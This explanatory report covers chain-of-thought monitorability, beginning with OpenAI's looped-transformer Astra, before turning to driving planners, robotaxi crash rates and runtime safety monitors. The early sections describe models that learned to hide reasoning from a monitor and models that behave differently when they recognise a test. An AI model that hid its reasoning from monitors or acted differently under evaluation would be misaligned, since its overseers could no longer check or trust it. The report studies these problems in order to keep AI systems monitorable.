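In September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. A network with this design, also called a looped transformer, passes each token through some of its layers several times. For example, a 60-layer network that runs its middle 20 layers three times carries out 100 steps per token with the weights of only 60 layers. It can therefore do a longer chain of reasoning before writing each token. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, says the design is attractive because it is efficient, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models. The drawback is that some of the reasoning no longer appears in words.

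OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about the ability to monitor reasoning and has worked to preserve it since its first reasoning models. He expects monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes the report and denies that Astra thinks in a hidden layer. The company accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says it didn't intend this. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, OpenAI also says that recurrent depth didn't cause the decline in monitorability.

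OpenAI's own study in November found that some architectural changes let models do more without written reasoning, so the critics' mechanism is plausible. But looping may not explain much of what happened with Astra, because getting better at predicting text has the same effect, and Astra presumably improved at that too. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to compare two models that differ only in whether they use looping.

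Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent. If one company gains efficiency this way, others may follow and use more looping, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI merged the three parts of ChatGPT's voice mode under the same pressure.

### Training models to keep their reasoning informative

The obvious remedy would be to reward a model when a monitor can follow its reasoning. The danger is that the model learns to write whatever satisfies the monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in December, propose a reward that uses neither a monitor nor examples labelled good and bad. They add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

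information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty about the output after reading the reasoning

For example, if a model is equally likely to approve or refuse a payment, the uncertainty about its decision is 1 bit. If its reasoning lets a reader predict the decision with 90 percent confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning carries about 0.53 bits of information about the decision. Reasoning that would look the same whether the model approved or refused carries no information about the decision.

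Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues first tried this on three models that had been deliberately trained in ways that made their reasoning less useful. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor and learned to hide things from it, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. The extra training improved monitorability in all three. In models without such damage, it made unsafe answers easier for monitors and probes to predict, and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

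These results concern monitorability and don't show how much the method reduces capability. The training stage takes computation, and the reasoning may get longer, which would raise running costs as the small model's long reasoning does. A fair test would compare task success and tokens per task before and after training. Reasoning that predicts an output also may not explain it. "I will approve this payment" is highly informative about the decision, but a firm wants to know whether the model approved the payment because of the purchase order or a hidden instruction.

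Probes don't need the model to write anything down, so they might partly make up for less informative reasoning. The labelled compartments that Watts and Sokol propose would give probes something more definite to read. But according to Diario TI, OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes can detect new kinds of misbehaviour, which is one reason it passes on a random 5 percent of unflagged activity.

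### What outsiders can check

That random sample addresses a weakness in nearly all figures from production. A company can count its computation and refusals directly, and real traffic is a better guide to both than any benchmark, but the company can't count the attacks its checks miss. Suppose a filter stops 500 of a million requests and reviewers find that 20 of the 500 were attacks. The refusal rate would be the same whether the other 999,500 requests contained no attacks or 200. If the reviewers read a random 5 percent of those requests and find ten attacks, they can estimate that the filter missed about 200. That estimate leaves out any attacks that the reviewers also fail to recognise.

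Companies also choose which figures to release. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that they publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning reads, how faithfully it reflects what the model does, how much misbehaviour a monitor catches, and how much the reasoning helps the monitor. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none publishes all four. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the data from OpenAI's tests, along with the scoring code, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Outsiders can now repeat the tests on models whose reasoning they can read. For closed models, they would need the developer to grant access, which the disclosure proposal also recommends.

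A model's behaviour in tests may not match its behaviour in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, even though one would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often any one of them would ignore a warning.

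## Modular and end-to-end designs in cars and robots

Outsiders can check more about self-driving cars than about language models, because US regulators require companies to report crashes. Engineers have been building end-to-end driving systems alongside modular ones for more than 35 years, longer than any other field has compared the two designs.

### From camera to steering

A modular driving system passes information along a chain:

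1. Perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects and a map of the lanes.
2. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds.
3. Planning picks a path and a speed.
4. Control turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

A chain of modules can lose information that matters. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* points out that a perception module typically reports only an object's type and a box around it. A human driver who sees a cyclist glance over one shoulder might expect a turn, but a planner that receives only the word "cyclist" and a box has no information about the glance.

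An end-to-end system learns to produce driving commands directly from sensor data. ALVINN, a 1989 network with 29 hidden units, took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser scan and indicated how sharply to turn. It followed both simulated and real roads. Today's networks are much larger. Many learn by imitating recorded human driving, and others learn by trial and error in simulators.

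Hybrid designs keep separate parts but train them together. UniAD, a research system from 2023, has parts for tracking objects, mapping the road and forecasting motion, and engineers can read what each one produces. Its planner is a learned network that also uses those parts' internal signals. If UniAD drove into a parked car, an engineer could therefore see that it had detected the car and still not know why the planner didn't avoid it.

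### Why replaying recorded drives misleads

The easiest way to test a planner is to run it on a recorded drive and measure how far its plan is from what the human driver did. Researchers call this open-loop testing because the plan never moves the car. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so its mistakes affect the situations it has to handle next.

Suppose a planner drifts 10 centimetres to the right every second. In a replay, each new plan starts from the human driver's position, so the error keeps resetting to zero. In a 15-second simulation, the error accumulates and the car ends up 1.5 metres off course.

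Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, measured how badly open-loop and closed-loop results conflict. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. One of their learned planners received the centre line of its route and its own recent motion, but nothing about other vehicles. It got the best open-loop score of all the planners they tested, 86 out of 100, but only 54 in closed-loop driving. When they cut a rule-based planner's acceleration limit to a tenth of its usual value, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

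### The 2023 nuPlan challenge

That rule-based planner is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old for following the car in front:

acceleration = *a* × (1 − (*v* ÷ *v*₀)^δ − (*s** ÷ *s*)²)

Here *a* is the acceleration limit, *v* the current speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead and *s** the gap the planner tries to keep. The exponent δ sets how sharply acceleration falls near the target speed. If *a* is 1 m/s², δ is 4, the speed is 10 m/s, the target speed is 15 m/s and the desired gap is 20 metres, the car accelerates at 0.55 m/s² when the actual gap is 40 metres and brakes gently when it is 20 metres.

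Dauner and colleagues built a better planner, PDM-Closed, around this formula. PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate paths (five speeds at each of three positions in the lane), simulates each for four seconds, scores them for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even the best path would hit something within two seconds, it brakes hard instead. The table compares PDM-Closed with other planners on 1,118 scenarios in which the surrounding traffic reacts.

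| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 | 64 ms |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 | 100 ms |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 | 43 ms |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 77 | 27 ms |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 | 91 ms |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with a learned correction | 84 | 92 | 96 ms |

An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other entries. Its learned part changes only the plan beyond two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller does not use. The learned part therefore doubled the open-loop score, which also counted toward the challenge result, without changing how the car drove.

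The result was a fair criticism of learned planners, which researchers had mostly been comparing with one another. But the test favored rule-based planners in several ways. Every planner received perfect information about nearby objects and a detailed map. PDM-Closed scored its candidates much as the benchmark did. The simulated traffic also followed the Intelligent Driver Model. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by nuPlan's developers, acknowledges that this may have given planners based on the same model an unfair advantage.

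### More realistic traffic

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested that suspicion in *nuPlan-R* by replacing the rule-following cars with ones trained on real traffic. The new cars nudge around obstacles and give way at junctions, as people do. The table gives closed-loop scores on deliberately hard scenarios.

| Planner | Type | Rule-following traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
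| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with a learned correction | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |

The ranking reversed, but on randomly chosen scenarios PDM-Closed kept a small lead over Diffusion-Planner, 90.6 to 88.5, so the scores of rule-based planners seem to drop most when other drivers do something unusual. The new test may instead favor learned planners, because they and the simulated traffic both imitate recorded human driving. Diffusion-Planner also uses the same kind of network as the simulated cars.

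Rule-based planners have improved since then. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents one that replans more flexibly and clearly beats both PDM-Closed and recent hybrids built on PDM-Closed. The best nuPlan scores, however, come from combining rule-based and learned planners. *Mosaic* (2026) runs one of each and arbitrates between them with a readable decision structure. It outscored GIGAFLOW, a planner that learned entirely by driving among copies of itself, an approach in line with Sutton's bitter lesson. In scenarios with crashed cars to avoid, each of *Mosaic*'s planners scored zero alone and the combination scored 29.8, which is still poor but suggests that the two planners fail at different moments.

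### Swapping the planner inside UniAD

All the nuPlan results assume perfect perception, which no real car has. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) removed that assumption in the cleanest comparison of the two designs so far. It kept UniAD's perception frozen and replaced its learned planner with sixteen textbook planners, one at a time. Each received only UniAD's readable outputs, such as detected objects, forecasts and road outlines, and sent its plan to the same controller. The test covered 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images.

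UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Of the sixteen textbook planners, nine scored higher and seven lower, and the best scored 41.8. Choosing the best of sixteen after the test inflates the result, but the runner-up scored 41.0, and Look hadn't tuned any of them for this simulator.

The theorem about summaries implies that the best possible learned planner would have had the advantage, since it could use UniAD's internal signals as well as the readable outputs. The planner that training produced apparently didn't use those signals well enough to make up for its other faults.

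| Car that the simulator adds | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Driving the same way | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Steering at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |

The readable interface also let Look locate some of the faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner finished the route using the same perception, so the fault was in UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the fault could be in either perception or planning. Look couldn't have made this comparison with an ordinary end-to-end network.

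Caution reduced performance for most of the textbook planners. All sixteen collided less often per step driven than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also got further along their routes. The best one starts slowly, reaching 2.2 m/s after one second compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD. Its slow start doesn't explain its lead, which was largest where the two drove at about the same speed. When other cars steered at it, being slow was sometimes a disadvantage, because UniAD's faster planner had already gone past.

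The swap is good evidence that a hand-written planner can improve a particular hybrid, but weaker evidence about the best systems of late 2026. UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, ahead of every textbook planner. HUGSIM also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane. nuPlan does, and there the planner that won on HUGSIM scored 81.6 on a standard set of scenarios, while a simpler one that stuck to the mapped route scored 90.0.

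### How the companies describe their designs

Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its driving software, from early 2024, describe a single network trained end to end on video, which replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Wayve, a British company, has built its business on end-to-end learning. Mobileye, which supplies carmakers, combines learned networks with engineered parts and has published formulas for safe distances that its planning must follow. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, described its system in December 2025 as large learned parts that it trains together. These parts still produce objects and road features that people can read, and a separate layer checks each planned path.

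These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't tell how much hand-written code remains in each car. By these accounts, Waymo's design is closer to a hybrid with a built-in check than to the classic modular chain, so comparing Waymo with Tesla isn't really a test of modular against end-to-end driving.

### Crash rates on public roads

Waymo has by far the best published record. Its safety page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over those miles with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas. It excludes freeways from the human figures, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human count of injury crashes because people don't report about a third of them.

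An independent study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines*, used a different method. The researchers read the federal reports on 736 crashes of driverless and test vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each one. Only 22 percent of the crashes met that standard. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles by the end of 2024.

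The human rates in the two analyses differ widely, at 3.77 and 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, mainly because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and for location. But each analysis counts Waymo's own crashes by a standard that matches its human rate, and the reductions are almost the same, at 82 and 81 percent, so the result probably doesn't depend on which benchmark is used.

There is much less data on Tesla. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, with a safety monitor in every car. By mid-January 2026 the total was 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*, citing an analysis by the news site Electrek.

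| Fleet and type of crash | Miles | Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | Waymo |
| Waymo, any injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | Waymo |
| Waymo, any injury | 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | Teoh and colleagues |
| Waymo, worth reporting to police | 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | Teoh and colleagues |
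| Waymo, any reported to regulators | 127 million | about 10 | no equivalent | Dagens |
| Tesla robotaxis, any reported to regulators | 0.8 million | about 17.5 | no equivalent | Dagens |

The headline that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as people isn't a like-for-like comparison, because companies report minor bumps that most people never would. If 22 percent of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to report to police, the rate would be about 3.9 per million miles, close to the human rate. That estimate is probably too low, because regulators stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts in June 2025, just before Tesla's service began, and the monitors presumably prevented some crashes. The rule change also makes Tesla look better relative to Waymo, since many of Waymo's miles date from when companies had to report every scrape.

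In July 2026 Tesla said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" covered every crash worth reporting to police, average human drivers would have about 1.5 such crashes over that distance, and about 21 percent of the time they would have none by luck. Tesla's claim is therefore consistent with its cars being much safer than human drivers or no safer at all.

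Newer reports don't help much. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's purpose-built taxi, but without mileage we can't calculate a crash rate. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe deaths in privately owned Teslas whose driver assistance was reportedly on, and point out how much the federal records omit.

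For those private cars, Tesla advertises about one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers have. In a critical blog post, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues that the record is getting worse. City streets, where driving is harder, made up 42 percent of the miles in Tesla's October 2026 report, up from 36 percent a year earlier. The average could therefore worsen because people use the software more in cities, even if the software itself hasn't become worse.

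### What else differs between the fleets

| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Lidar (laser ranging), radar and cameras | Cameras only |
| People supervising | Nobody in the car; staff assist remotely | Safety monitors in the car at first, later some cars without |
| Scale in early 2026 | More than 2,000 cars in several cities | Fewer than 50 cars in part of Austin |
| Crash reports | Mostly readable, with mileage by city | Narratives withheld, occasional mileage |

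Any of these differences could matter more than architecture. A camera-only system has to estimate distance from images, and Boshouwers notes in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that glare or fog can blind it, leaving no other sensor to fall back on. If a Waymo car stops for a pedestrian at night whom a Tesla would have missed, the reason may be its lidar rather than its architecture.

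The type of road also affects the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes in the institute's study happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The Waymo miles studied included no freeways. Waymo later added freeways but paused that service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data*, an article about the company's record in Phoenix. Some of the fall in injuries also comes from empty cars, since the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes.

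A car's design doesn't guarantee its safety record. Cruise, like Waymo, used lidar and detailed maps and ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in the same period, but its service ended after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo published the mileage they needed.

To measure how architecture affects crash rates on real roads, a company would have to run modular and end-to-end software in identical cars, on the same streets, with the same supervision. None of the published crash rates comes from such a test. Waymo's record does show that a system with readable intermediate outputs and a separate check can have a much lower crash rate than average human drivers in the places where it operates. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a lower bar than the crash rate of careful drivers.

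### A simple controller behind a complex one

The hard-braking rule in PDM-Closed is a small example of runtime assurance, a much older idea. Its best-known form is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller runs the machine while a simple monitor checks that the situation is still recoverable. If the situation is about to become unrecoverable, the monitor hands control to a simple backup. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. The complex controller can be an unreadable neural network, and the developer can replace it without verifying the rest again.

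Consider a driverless shuttle whose backup does nothing but brake. The distance it needs to stop is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *b*)

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *b* the braking rate. Ten times a second, the monitor compares *d* with the clear distance ahead. If the shuttle could only just stop in time, the monitor takes over and brakes.

Suppose the shuttle approaches a bend with a clear view of only 30 metres ahead. With a delay of 0.5 seconds before braking and dry-road braking of 6 m/s², it could travel at up to 16.2 m/s and still stop within that distance. A careful engineer assumes wet-road braking of 4 m/s² and keeps 2 metres in reserve, which lowers the limit by 19 percent, to 13.1 m/s. On an open road, this margin would not slow the shuttle, because its view would extend much further than its stopping distance.

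| Monitor's assumptions, with 30 metres of clear road | Speed limit |
|---|---|
| Dry road, no reserve, 0.5-second delay | 16.2 m/s (58 km/h) |
| Wet road, 2 metres in reserve, 0.5-second delay | 13.1 m/s (47 km/h) |
| Same, 1-second delay | 11.5 m/s (41 km/h) |
| Same, 2-second delay | 9.0 m/s (32 km/h) |

The table also shows why the check has to be fast. In the nuPlan tests, simulating and scoring 15 candidate paths made PDM-Closed 64 milliseconds slower than the bare driving formula. Adding that to the half-second delay would lower the careful limit by only about 0.2 m/s. A large model that needed an extra 1.5 seconds to judge every movement would lower it by 4.1 m/s.

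The design has two weak points. First, the monitor needs a measurement of how far ahead the road is clear, and if that comes from the same learned perception the complex controller uses, both can miss the same obstacle. Measuring the distance with a separate laser would make the check more independent. Second, a stopped vehicle isn't perfectly safe. Waymo's car was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting, though the other vehicle usually caused them.

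### Guardrails for robots that run on large models

Robots increasingly use large general-purpose models to interpret instructions, plan tasks and sometimes control the motors directly. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that such robots need checks that no plan or command can bypass, and proposes two. A decision gate reviews the plan before the robot starts and can reject it, request another or ask the user to clarify. An action gate sits just before the motors and limits force, speed and distance, regardless of the plan.

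They argue for having both because each misses some dangers. A filter that prevents collisions can't detect that handing someone a knife blade-first is dangerous, and a language model that can detect this is too slow to stop a moving arm. Training the robot's main model to be safe helps in ordinary situations, but with training alone, nothing stops the model's mistakes from reaching the motors.

Two strict gates can also interfere with each other. Kim, Chen and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan to a counter when a child walks into its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and freeze the robot mid-step, still holding the pan. In their design, the decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep it 1 metre from the child. The distance for an object that could only bump into someone is 0.3 metres. The robot slows down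 and puts the pan somewhere further away.

The wider clearance can still make a task impossible. Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres wide and the child takes up 0.4 metres against one wall of a corridor. The robot needs a corridor 1.2 metres wide to pass the child with an ordinary object, and 1.9 metres wide with the pan. If the corridor is 1.5 metres wide, the robot can deliver a book but not the pan.

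The word "necessary" in the paper's title is stronger than its argument supports. Kim, Chen and colleagues show convincingly that each existing kind of safeguard misses something, which is a good reason to combine them, but they don't compare a robot that combines them with a well-trained robot that doesn't. They list delay as a drawback of using large models in the decision gate but don't measure it, and they don't report how often false alarms prevent a task from being completed. They also acknowledge that gates built on large models may share training data with the model they check, so the two could fail together.

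They sensibly suggest that the action gate can slow the robot down while the decision gate is still running. A two-second review before the robot sets off delays it only once, by two seconds. Inside the shuttle's control loop, the same review would add to the half-second delay and lower the shuttle's careful limit at the bend from 13.1 to 8.0 m/s, a drop of almost 40 percent.

### Systems without a stopping distance

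Some of this applies almost unchanged to software agents. If developers test an agent only on recorded sessions, it never has to recover from its own mistakes in those tests, just like a planner in a replay. Swapping one module while keeping the rest fixed would be as informative for the invoice agent as it was for UniAD.

The Simplex design also works for actions that have a measurable limit and can safely be delayed, such as payments. The invoice agent's payer can enforce a $5,000 cap with a line of ordinary code, and holding a bill until a person reviews it is usually harmless. Deleting files can be similar if the system keeps a copy for a month.

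Advice, research plans and persuasive text have no equivalent of a braking formula. To judge whether a paragraph will lead someone to do harm, a monitor needs much of the same understanding as the model that wrote it. It therefore becomes another large model, as in the filters around chatbots, rather than a few lines of verified code. This brings back the false alarms and shared blind spots that a simple monitor was meant to avoid. There may also be no safe state to return to, since nobody can take back a secret once an agent has sent it.
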